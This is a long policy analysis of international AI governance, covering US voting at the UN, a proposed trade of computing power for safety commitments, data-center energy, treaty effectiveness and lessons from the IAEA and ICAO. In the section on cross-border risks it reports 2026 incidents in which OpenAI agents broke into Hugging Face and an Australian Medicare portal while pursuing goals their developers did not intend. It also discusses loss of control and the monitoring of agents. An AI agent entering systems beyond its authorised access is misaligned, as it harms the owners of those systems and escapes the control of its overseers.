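The United States responded to similar wording by dissociating itself in the cybersecurity case and voting "no" on the Chornobyl text. It may have cared more about keeping the cybersecurity consensus, while Russia and others were going to oppose the Chornobyl text anyway. The United States was also negotiating with Russia over the war in Ukraine that winter, so its stated reason for the "no" vote may not have been its only one.

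The same week, the UN Environment Assembly in Nairobi adopted Kenya's proposed resolution on the environmental sustainability of AI. Coalition for Sustainable AI's *Adoption of a first multilateral resolution on AI and the environment* calls it the first of its kind. The United States dissociated itself from the resolution and from everything else the meeting adopted. According to Nation.Africa's *Washington breaks with UNEA-7, says assembly has strayed from core mandate* (2025), US objections included "divisive gender ideology", climate "theatre", vague redistribution of wealth and new tasks without funding.

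Other governments besides the United States resisted environmental wording. Kenya, Norway, Colombia and the European Union wanted the UN to study AI systems "across their lifecycle", a phrase broad enough to include their manufacture and disposal. Saudi Arabia, Russia and the United Arab Emirates wanted to delete it, and the final text left it out, according to a Climate Home News report that Little Bunker (2025) reposted.

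| Text | United States | Objection it stated |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity, autumn 2025 | Joined consensus, dissociated from paragraphs of the report | References to gender and the development goals |
| Military AI, autumn 2025 | Voted against | UN control over AI |
| AI and the environment, December 2025 | Dissociated | Wording, cost and mandate of the whole meeting |
| Chornobyl, December 2025 | Voted against | References to the 2030 Agenda |
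| Scientific Panel's members, February 2026 | Voted against | UN's mandate, unclear selection |

### Whether removing the wording would win American support

Removing the wording would probably win US support for some technical texts and, judging by the reason the United States gave, might have changed the Chornobyl vote. It would have made little difference to the two AI votes in the table. The February 2026 vote was on a list of 40 people, so there was no passage on gender or climate to delete. In its statement on military AI, the United States objected to the UN's role but not to any development wording.

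Under the August 2025 resolution, the Global Dialogue should support the development goals, yet the United States let the resolution pass less than six months after denouncing those goals. Whether a text mentions development therefore doesn't reliably predict whether the United States will oppose it.

In many resolutions in the General Assembly's disarmament committee, the United States proposed replacing "achieving SDGs" with "achieving global prosperity". It said it regretted that the sponsors would not agree, and in 16 texts it dissociated itself from passages on the goals, gender or a related UN pact. The sponsors' refusal is understandable. Rich countries have already endorsed the goals, so poorer governments can cite them when asking for help, whereas "global prosperity" refers to no earlier promise. Sponsors who gave up the Group of 77's wording would also risk losing many dependable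 votes to gain one uncertain US vote.

Concrete offers of help, like those in the New Delhi declaration, might be easier for both sides to accept. A UN text could include offers of training for regulators or computing time for universities and leave out the 2030 Agenda. Changing the wording would not, however, remove Washington's objection to the UN's role.

### Computing access in return for safety commitments

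Issue linkage means tying two subjects together in one negotiation so that each side gains something it wants. Suppose the United States wants 20 developing countries to report serious AI incidents within three days, identify customers who rent very large amounts of computing power, and admit inspectors to large data centers. The 20 governments see some benefit in this, but it would require money and staff to address a danger they consider remote. They want computing power, which the United States has no strong reason to give away.

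The table assigns invented values to each part, with a positive number for a gain and a negative one for a loss.

| Agreement | United States | Partner countries |
|---|---|---|
| Safety commitments alone | +5 | −1 |
| Computing access alone | −3 | +5 |
| Both together | +2 | +4 |

The partners would reject the safety agreement on its own, and the United States would reject the computing agreement. Both would accept the package.

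The computing half need not take much from the United States, which has about 75% of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers. Transferring 1% of that would move about 0.75% of the world total. All countries other than the United States and China together have about 10%, so the transfer would give them about 7.5% more computing power. The percentage increase would be far larger for 20 countries that start with very little.

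The United States could give partners a yearly allocation of computing time on machines that stay under American control. If a partner stopped reporting incidents, the United States would withhold the next year's allocation, whereas it could not easily recover chips it had already shipped. But partners would worry about losing access for unrelated reasons, such as a trade dispute, and would probably want published conditions and notice before any suspension.

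The administration already offers a version of the computing half of this hypothetical bargain through its export program. It could add safety conditions country by country without accepting any role for the UN, an approach that fits its stated principles better than a universal agreement. The bargain would not directly restrain China, and it would do little to restrain laboratories in countries that didn't need the computing.

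Linking subjects can also overload a negotiation. Suppose each subject has an independent 90% chance of agreement, and the whole package fails if any one subject does. A package of five subjects would then succeed about 59% of the time, and a package of ten about 35%. In real negotiations the chances are not independent, and a good trade between subjects makes agreement more likely, but under a consensus rule every extra subject gives some government another reason to block the package.

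Something like this happened to the General Assembly's main resolution on humanitarian aid in December 2025. Governments had adopted it by consensus for 33 years. This time one delegation asked for changes to more than 70 paragraphs, according to the United Nations. The United States then proposed four amendments on sexual and reproductive healthcare and on climate, and Russia proposed one against unilateral sanctions. Sweden, which led the negotiations, withdrew the text rather than let the amendments go to a vote. Each side could blame the other for putting politics into a text about emergency aid.

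Opponents of the disputed passages had nothing to gain from them, so there was no trade in that case. Most references to the development goals in security texts also offer opponents nothing. Negotiators who want an exchange between safety and computing should probably limit the package to those two subjects and raise gender and climate elsewhere, even if they care about those issues too.

### Data-center electricity and emissions

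The most measurable evidence for including fairness and the environment in AI governance concerns climate. Data centers used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, 17% more than the year before, according to *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* (2026) by the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises mostly rich governments. In April 2026, the IEA projected that they would use 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, about 3% of world electricity demand. In its November outlook, it raised the projection to 1,000 and attributed about 75% of the increase to AI-optimized facilities, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026).

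Data centers still produce a small share of the world's carbon dioxide emissions, 0.5% in 2024 according to Carbon Brief. In the April projection, their emissions double to around 350 million tonnes in 2035, or about 2% of power sector emissions. In the November outlook, they rise 70% by 2030, according to Mint's *US, China lead AI expansion*. By then gas would supply about 60% of the electricity for American AI data centers, and coal about half for Chinese ones. The two leading countries are therefore likely to fall far short of the entirely renewable power that Guterres requested by 2030.

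A rise of 70% in a few years is a serious problem for climate policy, but the main remedies are cleaner power stations and better grids, which governments also need for factories and cars. An AI body would add little to the work of the climate bodies, some of which the United States is leaving. An AI body could be more useful by getting companies to report their energy use in a common format, since the IEA says that better disclosure would improve its projections.

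Power bills are mostly a domestic matter. The IEA finds that data centers can raise prices where electricity is scarce and may lower them where there is spare capacity, because more customers then share the cost of existing plants and lines. Bills also depend on whether regulators charge the cost of new grid connections to the data center or to all customers, which no UN forum decides.

### The November 2026 votes

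On November 3, voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures on data centers and favored new limits or requirements in 40 of them, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, a town of about 800 people, where the mayor and the chamber of commerce campaigned against the proposed limits and about three-quarters of voters rejected them. The Straits Times' *US midterms* (2026) reports a higher count of at least 45 measures.

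The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) says in its headline that all of the states voted for bans, which overstates the result. Many measures apply only to data centers above a certain size, typically 25 megawatts of power demand, or only for a limited period, such as 180 days. At least six places voted to ban construction. One Kansas measure places a 10-year ban on data centers that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, and only another public vote can reverse it.

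The result is still striking because technology companies and their allies outspent the local campaigns by roughly 100 to 1, according to an estimate by Data Center Resistance, which opposes the projects. Voters complained mainly about utility bills and developers who revealed their plans late. The places that held votes were not a random sample of the country, and many had a disputed project or petition. A Quinnipiac University poll in September found broader opposition, with 72% of voters against a new data center in their own community.

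These votes are good evidence that Americans care about the problems AI causes at home. None of the measures concerned international bodies, so the votes are poor evidence of whether Americans want to join them. The votes also count against Kratsios's claim that climate and equity become excuses for centralization, because people worried about power, water and pollution gave more control to towns and counties.

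Local power caps can affect frontier AI even when voters aren't concerned about catastrophic risk. A training run of 10^26 operations that takes 100 days at a 40-megawatt site would take about 160 days under a 25-megawatt cap. Developers can avoid the delay by building in another county, so the caps don't amount to a policy on dangerous models.

### Whether talk of extinction crowds out present harms

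Critics of existential-risk talk often say that it distracts people from immediate problems. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this claim in three online experiments with 10,800 people in total. The first, in February 2024, included 3,000 Americans. The second, in May, included 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, included 4,800 Americans.

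The researchers assigned people to four groups. Three groups each read five news headlines with short introductions. One group read about AI's existential risks, one about its immediate risks and one about its benefits. The fourth was a control group and read no headlines. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that differences in tone would not affect the results. Depending on the study, participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, or how large their impact would be.

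Headlines about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing an existential disaster, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. If the headlines also distracted people from immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen. The table shows the change compared with the control group. The adjusted p-value corrects for the large number of hypotheses tested, and values below 0.05 are conventionally considered statistically significant.

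| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

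Only one of the seven changes is in the direction the critics predict. It narrowly misses significance after the correction, and the larger third study did not reproduce it. In every group of the third study, people rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones. These results are fairly strong evidence against the claim that a few alarming headlines make people care less about bias or lost jobs. They are weaker evidence about the effects of years of such coverage, or about people outside the United States and Britain.

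The experiments support Harris's view that the public can worry about both kinds of harm. Governments are more constrained because they can't spend the same money and officials' time on both. In Geneva, attention to one did not obviously reduce attention to the other. Several guests at the July 2026 discussion organized by Tanner and colleagues thought the Scientific Panel's report had widened the UN's attention beyond capacity-building to include safety and security. But governments that want computing power may not give much time to incident reporting in negotiations over the common text for May 2027 unless they get something in return.

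## Which AI risks a country cannot handle alone

A government can ask for computing power in exchange for AI incident reports only if someone else needs the reports. How much the United States needs them depends on which AI dangers American law can contain alone. People who disagree about joining international bodies often disagree first about which dangers those are.

Some harms from AI stay in the country where people use the system, and some arrive in imported products. Others can reach a country even if it has banned the technology that caused them.

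| Reach | Examples | What one country's law can do | What it needs from others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local | Biased hiring software, wrongful arrests, higher power bills | Most of the work | Little beyond advice |
| Exported through products | Faulty medical translation, chatbots that harm children | Set conditions for sale or ban the product | Facts about how the product works, and action against sellers abroad |
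| Reaches others whatever they do | Engineered pathogens, cyberattacks, loss of control | Regulate its own developers and limit the damage | Precautions in the country where the danger starts |

### Local harms and imported products

National policy seems to greatly affect local harms. In its July 2026 report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI compares the United States and Denmark. Employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI has fallen by roughly 15% relative to other workers, while Danish data show almost no effect on jobs, hours or wages. The Panel takes this as evidence that the same technology can have different results under different institutions. The comparison is loose, because the American figure covers only young workers. Still, a government can change its own labor law, training and unemployment benefits without other countries' agreement.

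Imported products are harder to control. The Panel's report describes a machine translation error involving Tigrinya, which has 7 to 9 million speakers in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, that turned a sentence about intravenous antibiotics into one about intravenous insecticides. A health ministry could keep such a tool out of its hospitals only if it found the fault first, and most countries lack the expertise to assess the most capable models. The European Union, with a market of 450 million people, can make developers answer questions before they sell there, but Eritrea doesn't have that power. Governments in Eritrea's position have good reason to want shared testing. The United States mostly exports these products, so it can give more help with testing than it needs from others.

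A ban on sales also does little when the product is a file that anyone can download. The Panel reports an estimate that 1.2 million children in 11 countries of the global South have had their images turned into sexualized deepfakes. Their governments can prosecute offenders at home but cannot make a foreign developer take back a model that people have already copied.

### Pathogens, cyberattacks and loss of control

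A contagious pathogen would cross borders however strictly a country regulated its own laboratories, but the evidence on how likely AI is to help someone make one is thin. The International AI Safety Report of February 2026, by Bengio and colleagues, found that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices making biological weapons. That is much weaker evidence than tests showing that the models do give such help. The report also says it remains hard to tell how much the need for materials still holds novices back.

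The Scientific Panel reached a similar view five months later. It found that AI is gradually lowering the expertise needed to develop and use engineered organisms as weapons, but that scientists still poorly understand the extent of the risk. Its mandate excludes military matters, so it did not assess what AI could do for a government's weapons program. Both reports justify precautions, but neither estimates the probability of an engineered pandemic, so they don't establish how expensive those precautions should be.

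The evidence on cyberattacks is much better. Bengio and colleagues report that criminals and government-linked groups already use AI in their operations, and that in one competition an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. According to the announcement of the International AI Safety Report (2026), underground marketplaces sell ready-made AI tools that reduce the skill an attacker needs.

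In newer figures from the Panel's July report, the top score on CyberGym rose from 22.6% to 83.1% in about a year. CyberGym tests whether an AI agent can reproduce known flaws in real software. One advanced model found a 27-year-old flaw that let a remote attacker crash machines running OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security.

People in every country run much of the same software, so an attacker can use a newly found flaw almost anywhere, and a fix can be applied just as widely. With AI's help, Firefox's developers fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. Bengio and colleagues were uncertain whether attackers or defenders would gain more. A country can protect itself better by updating its systems quickly, but it can't stop attacks at their source.

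The two bodies appear to disagree about loss of control. Bengio and colleagues, using evidence published before December 2025, wrote in February that current systems lacked the abilities to cause it. On September 21, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI released *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), a brief on the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. It lists three conditions that were all present in that incident: a goal the developers did not intend, the ability to pursue it, and an environment that allowed it.

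Much of the disagreement comes from how the two documents define loss of control. The February report defined it as AI operating outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it, which does not describe the July incident, because people stopped the agents. The September brief uses the term for any situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. It does not predict a severe case, though it warns that a local failure could spread across national borders. The evidence has become more worrying since February, but it does not show that an AI system could yet permanently escape human control. The two assessments are also less independent than they look, because Bengio helped lead both.

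### Who was told about the 2026 incidents

The break-in at the Australian government website is the clearest case of a company's AI agent entering a foreign government's system. The agent got into a portal for statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. The government found no sign that it had reached personal information. TechSpot's *OpenAI's AI agent breached an Australian government system* (2026) gives the date of the breach, and Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026) reports most of what followed:

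- June 18: An OpenAI agent enters the portal, which the agency Services Australia runs.
- August: OpenAI learns of the breach, by its own account.
- September 10: OpenAI sends an email to a general Australian government mailbox.
- September 15: The report reaches the Australian Cyber Security Centre.
- September 23: Prime Minister Albanese tells the public.

The Australian government therefore heard nothing for 84 days, and its cyber agency for 89. A strict duty to report would have shortened the delay by 40 days at most, since OpenAI did not know about the breach before August. The rest of the delay came from OpenAI's failure to notice what its agent had done. A treaty on sharing information would not have fixed that, though a rule requiring developers to monitor their agents might have.

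OpenAI took about a week to detect the mid-July break-in at Hugging Face, according to The Straits Times' *Australia PM Albanese says OpenAI agent breached government website in June*. OpenAI disclosed the break-in that month. Hugging Face is an American company, so this incident is weaker evidence of cross-border danger, although developers in many countries depend on its platform. Anthropic, Google and Meta have also disclosed that their agents entered outside systems.

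Australia could have made the website harder to enter before the June breach. Beyond that, it depended on precautions at a company in San Francisco, so regulating Australian AI developers would not have prevented the breach.

### A worked example with two countries

An example with invented numbers can show why two sensible governments might both fail to take a precaution that would benefit them. Suppose an AI disaster would cost the United States and China $300 billion each. Each country can take a precaution, such as strict testing before models are released, that costs it $4 billion and cuts the chance of the disaster by 1 percentage point. Each precaution is then worth $3 billion (1 percent of $300 billion) to each country, whoever pays for it.

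A country that acts alone gives up 4 and gains 3, so it ends up 1 worse off. If both countries act, each gives up 4 and gains 6, so each ends up 2 better off.

| | China acts | China does not act |
|---|---|---|
| United States acts | US +2, China +2 | US −1, China +3 |
| United States does not act | US +3, China −1 | US 0, China 0 |

Each country is better off by 1 if it doesn't act, whatever the other does, because it saves 4 and gives up only 3. So neither acts, although both would prefer that both did. An agreement could get both to act if each could check that the other was keeping it.

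Bengio makes the same point. He expects countries to see an international agreement as in their rational interest. "You want the other guy to follow some rules, and vice versa," he said in Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), comparing AI with nuclear weapons. Like the example, his comparison assumes that both sides fear the disaster about equally.

But the United States has more of the leading AI laboratories than China, so its precaution may reduce the chance more. Suppose the American precaution cuts the chance by 1.5 percentage points, which is worth 4.5 to each country, and the Chinese one cuts it by 0.8 points, which is worth 2.4 to each. Each precaution still costs 4.

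The United States now gains 0.5 by acting alone, so it acts. China would lose 1.6 by adding its own precaution, so it doesn't, but it still benefits from the American one. The Chinese precaution would be worth 2.4 to the United States, so both countries would gain if the United States gave China something worth between 1.6 and 2.4 in return for it. If that compensation is worth 2, each country ends up 0.4 better off than without the deal. The compensation could be money, a lower tariff or access to some kinds of chip.

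The example has so far ignored American officials' worry that a country that slows down alone will lose its lead. Suppose this lowers the American payoff from acting alone by 1. The United States would then lose 0.5 by acting alone, and neither country would act. A deal in which both act would leave each of them 2.9 better off without any payment, because China could no longer count on American protection without acting itself. Washington may therefore bargain better if it refuses to go first, but if the talks fail, neither country has any protection.

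The example also assumes that the effects of each country's precautions add together. For some dangers, the least careful country may matter most, since a terrorist turned away by one country's AI companies can go to another's. Suppose the precautions cut the chance by 2 points if both countries take them and achieve nothing otherwise. Each country would gain 2 by acting if it trusted the other to act, and it would gain nothing by cheating. The two governments would then mainly need reassurance, which a hotline and regular meetings can help provide.

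The model leaves out other factors. Nobody knows the real probabilities, and a government that thinks the disaster nearly impossible will see no shared benefit in precautions. The precautions might also delay useful medicines or products. Governments deal with each other repeatedly, so one that cheats this year may face retaliation next year, which makes cooperation easier than in the example. The model also includes only two countries. All other countries would benefit from the precautions, and some might help pay for them, but each would prefer that another country did.

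### How much American law could do alone

In the unequal version of the example, the United States acting alone removes 1.5 of the 2.3 points that the two countries could remove together, which is about 65% of the possible protection. Opponents of international bodies can argue that the real world is similar because most frontier AI is American, so American law could provide most of the protection.

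Good evidence supports this argument. The United States has about 75% of the leading AI computing power, and China has 15%. The Panel counted 107 notable AI models in 2025, of which 59 came from the United States, 35 from China and 13 from everywhere else. Nvidia, an American company, has at least 80% of the world market for designing AI chips. All four companies that disclosed break-ins by their AI agents in 2026 are American.

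Congress could require those companies to monitor their agents, test models before release and tell foreign victims promptly. American courts could enforce the rules, and the government would not need to persuade China or wait for a consensus in Geneva. Foreigners would benefit too. A good American law might have spared Australia most of the 84 days it went without knowing. The argument for acting alone is hard to rebut when the risk is loss of control of the most advanced AI, as long as American companies remain clearly ahead.

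The share of computing power can be misleading, though. A developer needs a certain amount of computing to build a dangerous model, regardless of how much more the United States has. Fifteen percent of a large and growing total may be enough. The figures also cover only computing clusters that outsiders know about.

If Chinese developers have a fifth of the American computing power and use it in the same way, they would need only about 11 months to match an American training run, at the sixfold yearly gain in efficiency that Ho and colleagues estimated. This rough calculation assumes that good ideas reach both countries. Training on the outputs of American models would shorten the delay, and tighter chip controls would probably lengthen it.

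China has also been catching up in the number of models. According to Fudan University in Shanghai, 61 top-tier models in 2023 were American and 15 were Chinese, a ratio of about four to one. If the Panel counted in a similar way, the ratio had fallen below two to one by 2025. The number of models is a poor measure of their quality, but Chinese developers now make the best open-weight models, which trail the leading American systems by some months.

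The developer of an open-weight model publishes the trained model itself, so anyone can run it and change it. This especially benefits researchers and companies in poorer countries, which can adapt a model to their own languages and keep sensitive data at home. But users can also retrain the model to remove its safeguards, and the Panel rates the developer's ability to limit misuse after release as "almost none". American companies with closed models can at least cut off a customer, though the Panel doesn't rate their control over those models as adequate either.

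American law can therefore delay misuse. If it kept a dangerous ability from the public in January, a Chinese model with the same ability might be available to download before the end of the year. A delay of that length would help against cyberattacks. In April 2026, American developers gave selected organizations early access to models that are good at finding software flaws, so that these organizations could repair widely used software before attackers had similar tools. Months would help less against an engineered pathogen, because countries need years to build up laboratories, vaccine factories and stocks of protective equipment.

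In *AI-enabled Intrusions* (Homeland Security News Wire, 2025), analysts associated with ASPI, an Australian security think tank, argue that the long-term danger in cybersecurity comes less from the misuse of Western models than from foreign AI industries able to run automated attacks on a large scale. They recommend collective defense among like-minded countries. If their analysis is right, the United States needs foreign help, but probably from allies.

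Chinese open models are a reason to want restraint from China, but a UN forum has no power to compel it. The Panel suggests that shared standards could prevent companies and countries from competing by cutting back on safety. For open models, the most important standard is what a developer must test before release, because a published model can never be withdrawn. Beijing could impose such a rule by itself, agree on it with Washington, or accept it as part of a wider set of rules. The wider rules would have the advantage that they could also cover developers in France, the United Arab Emirates, Russia and elsewhere who publish open models.

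Such a request would also be easier if the United States passed its own rules first. Beijing has little reason to require testing of Chinese open models while the American testing framework remains voluntary.

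## Whether international bodies change what states do

An agreement between Washington and Beijing on testing open models would help only if it led the two governments to do something they would not have done otherwise. The same is true of every body in this dispute. Joining is only a gesture if membership changes nothing, but if it changes a lot, the United States gives something up by joining, and opponents can reasonably ask how much.

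### Studies of treaties

Governments have concluded more than 250,000 international treaties, but researchers have measured the effects of very few. *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) pooled the existing evidence. According to Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*, an interview with co-author Mathieu Poirier, the team searched about 24,000 records and found 224 relevant studies. They combined the 82 that reported enough detail and analyzed 53 treaties.

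Trade and finance treaties consistently had the effects governments intended. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, the sea and security had no detectable benefit on average. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child was associated with more child labor, while the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade was associated with less.

The team also compared four design features: complaint procedures, oversight, transparency and enforcement (such as financial sanctions or expulsion). Outside trade and finance, only enforcement was associated with better results. This is discouraging for the Council of Europe's AI convention, which relies on national reports and a regular conference of its members.

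Smaller negotiations seemed to produce more effective treaties. Poirier and Hoffman's *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* reports that treaties negotiated through economic organizations such as the OECD had measurable effects, while those negotiated through UN agencies did not. Supporters of small groups could cite both findings. But economic organizations mostly negotiate economic treaties, so the subject of the treaties may explain the second finding better than the forum does.

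The study's pooled figures measure how clearly researchers could detect an effect, but give little information about its size. To combine outcomes as different as child labor and pollution, the team converted each result to a Z-statistic, which is the estimated effect divided by its standard error (a measure of uncertainty). An improvement of 10 points with a standard error of 5 has a Z of 2, and so does an improvement of 1 point with a standard error of 0.5. Some treaties may also look ineffective because few people have studied them well.

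Averages also obscure individual successes such as the Montreal Protocol of 1987, under which countries phased out nearly all production of the main chemicals that damage the ozone layer. The protocol restricts trade in those chemicals with non-members and helps poorer countries pay for the change, though affordable substitutes also made compliance easier.

One finding could favor a forum like the Global Dialogue. Effects were larger when researchers measured them at signing than after ratification, and Hoffman and Poirier infer that negotiating may change governments' behavior more than the legal duties that follow. Another explanation, less favorable to such forums, is that governments tend to sign when they are already changing course.

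Later research suggests that the effect of an agreement depends on who signs it. *Network Context and the Effectiveness of International Agreements* examined defense agreements between pairs of countries on matters such as joint exercises and sharing classified information. Pairs with many partners in common cooperated more under their agreements. This gives some reason to expect the same AI agreement to have more effect among allies than among rivals, though it does not directly test the 2022 result, because Hoffman and colleagues excluded two-country treaties.

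### Scientific assessment: the IPCC

The IPCC has no power over governments, so its reports have an effect only if someone uses them. Its previous report informed the deal at the 2023 climate summit, where nearly 200 countries agreed to transition away from fossil fuels, according to TRT World's *Countries alarmed as US withdrawal delays key UN climate assessment*. Yet global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels have risen by more than half since 1990. They might have risen further without the IPCC, but 38 years of increasingly certain findings have not been enough to make governments cut them.

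Governments' dispute over when the IPCC should publish its next reports suggests that they expect the reports to have consequences. Many rich countries, small island states and the poorest countries want the next three main reports by 2028, in time for a review of progress under the Paris climate agreement. Saudi Arabia, Russia, India, China and Kenya have resisted that deadline, arguing that scientific rigor and wider participation require more time. Down To Earth's *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues* reports that on December 4, 2026, the members agreed on a budget for 2027 but again put off a decision on the timetable.

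Governments do not approve the AI Scientific Panel's reports, so the panel is less exposed to this kind of delay, but governments may also find its conclusions easier to ignore.

### Inspection: the International Atomic Energy Agency

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to build them and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In return they get access to civilian nuclear technology. Only North Korea has withdrawn, and no country has produced a nuclear weapon while subject to the treaty and its inspections, according to CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*

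That impressive record may partly reflect which countries joined, since those with no interest in the bomb had good reason to sign. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* lists 13 quantitative studies. Six found that the treaty was associated with less proliferation, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship.

In a 2016 study, the political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to correct for the fact that countries choose whether to join the treaty. They estimated how likely each country was to ratify it in a given year, then compared members and non-members that otherwise looked alike. Non-members had a 6.65% chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a year, compared with 1.14% for members. The matching cannot be perfect, since a government that wants a bomb has good reason to hide it. But the hidden differences would have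 to be quite large to reverse the result, so the study is fairly good evidence that a security treaty with inspections can work.

The IAEA is better at finding violations than at ending them. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, notes that the agency's board declared Iran in breach in June 2025, years after the violations. Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites within two weeks, outside any IAEA procedure. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, as the treaty allows on 90 days' notice.

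Many scholars doubt that governments could create an equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency for AI. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from nuclear history. Common objections are that software is harder to monitor than uranium, that private companies lead the work, and that governments don't agree on the danger as they did after Hiroshima. Rost adds that inspectors can count centrifuges without matching the skill of the engineers who built them, whereas people who test an AI model can show that it has an ability but can't prove that it lacks one. Counting chips avoids part of this problem but doesn't show what a finished model can do.

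*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) is more optimistic, arguing that the key states agree to a remarkable degree that frontier AI could threaten national security. They probably do, but states can agree that something is dangerous without agreeing to restrain themselves. In 1946 the United States proposed international control of atomic energy in the Baruch Plan, and the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. According to one work in Hatz's review, the NPT became possible only after each superpower could devastate the other and both wanted to stop the bomb from spreading.

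The NPT also left in place the weapons of the five nuclear-armed states it recognizes, including the United States and China, and it aims its inspections at everyone else. Its success is therefore evidence that inspections can slow the spread of a dangerous technology to new countries, but much weaker evidence that they could restrain the United States and China, which already lead in AI.

### Technical standards: civil aviation

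The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency that governments founded in the 1940s, sets standards for pilots' licenses, aircraft safety, navigation and accident investigation. It audits national regulators and publishes the serious failings it finds. ICAO cannot ground an airline, but other governments can then refuse flights from that country.

After an ICAO audit in 2015 found serious weaknesses in Thailand's safety oversight, Japan and South Korea stopped Thai airlines from adding flights, and the United States downgraded the country's safety rating. Thailand created a new aviation regulator and rechecked its airlines, and ICAO lifted its warning in 2017. The government changed its conduct because its airlines lost business when it failed the audit, which fits the finding that economic treaties work best.

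Robert Trager and colleagues proposed a similar organization for AI in 2023. It would certify countries' regulation of AI, and members would refuse AI products from countries that failed certification. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* points out that ICAO, unlike the IAEA, has no non-proliferation regime behind it. The threat of lost sales might sway a government that wants to export AI, but it would do little to stop a secret military project.

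| Body | What it relies on | Whether AI has it |
|---|---|---|
| IPCC | Published research that outsiders can check | Partly; developers keep much of the evidence about their newest models |
| IPCC | Treaty talks that use its reports | Only nonbinding talks, such as the 2027 Global Dialogue |
| IAEA | Material that inspectors can measure | Yes for chips, no for a model's abilities |
| IAEA | A reward for accepting inspection | Not yet; access to computing power could serve |
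| IAEA | Great powers that want the same restraint | Not so far |
| ICAO | Detailed standards that regulators can audit | Barely; the testing network has published its first guide |
| ICAO | Governments willing to refuse unsafe products | Mainly the EU, because of the size of its market |

### When a leading power leaves or never joins

Countries rarely leave international organizations. *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2026) counts 387 withdrawals between 1914 and 2022, or three to four a year worldwide. Governments carry out only about a tenth of their threats to leave, and about half of those that leave come back. The United States rejoined UNESCO in 2003 and 2023, and its latest exit takes effect on December 31, 2026.

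Some argue that governments usually leave international bodies, or threaten to, as a way of bargaining. In 2018 Trump threatened to quit the Universal Postal Union, which sets the terms on which countries deliver each other's mail. He won lower costs for the United States, particularly relative to China, and the United States stayed. But exit alone rarely leads to deep reform, and a country that leaves damages its reputation for keeping commitments.

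When one state leaves an international body, few others usually follow. The exceptions tend to occur when a powerful state leaves, as when Britain left the UN Industrial Development Organization in 2012 and eight countries followed by 2017. Nothing similar has happened with the Scientific Panel, where only Paraguay voted with the United States.

International organizations generally survive withdrawals. In a statistical study, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2024) found that the exit of a founding member can hasten an organization's end, while the exit of an economically powerful state seems to help it survive, often because the organization reforms or the state returns. The United States is economically powerful and often a founder too, so the two findings suggest opposite effects when it leaves. If they apply to AI bodies at all, the United States leaving one it helped to found, such as GPAI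 or the testing network, is more worrying than its hostility to the UN panel. But the research covers formal organizations with a treaty, a secretariat and regular meetings, and most AI bodies are much less formal.

The American break with the IPCC is a recent test of what happens to a scientific body when a member withdraws support. In February 2025 the Trump administration halted the participation of US scientists and skipped a planning meeting in Hangzhou. The United States had given the IPCC about $1.7 million a year under Biden and gave nothing in the first half of 2025, according to Ekonomim's *İklim krizinin bilimsel hafızasını tutan IPCC, finansman kriziyle karşı karşıya*. The IPCC considered moving meetings online and cutting translation, and its chair warned that the next reports were at risk.

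The panel's work has continued despite the American exit. The American Geophysical Union (AGU) reports that American universities and scientific societies now support US researchers' participation through their own alliance. The dispute over the timetable is mainly between other governments, so the American exit does not explain it. A scientific panel can evidently continue without its richest member, though with less money and probably fewer experts from poor countries, whose participation takes up much of the budget.

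A country can also follow the rules of a treaty it has never joined. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, completed in 1982, sets rules for navigation, fishing and seabed mining. The United States has not ratified it, but in 1983 President Ronald Reagan announced that the country would respect its provisions on traditional uses of the oceans. He also claimed the 200-nautical-mile economic zone that the convention allows. The US Navy has long relied on the convention's navigation rules.

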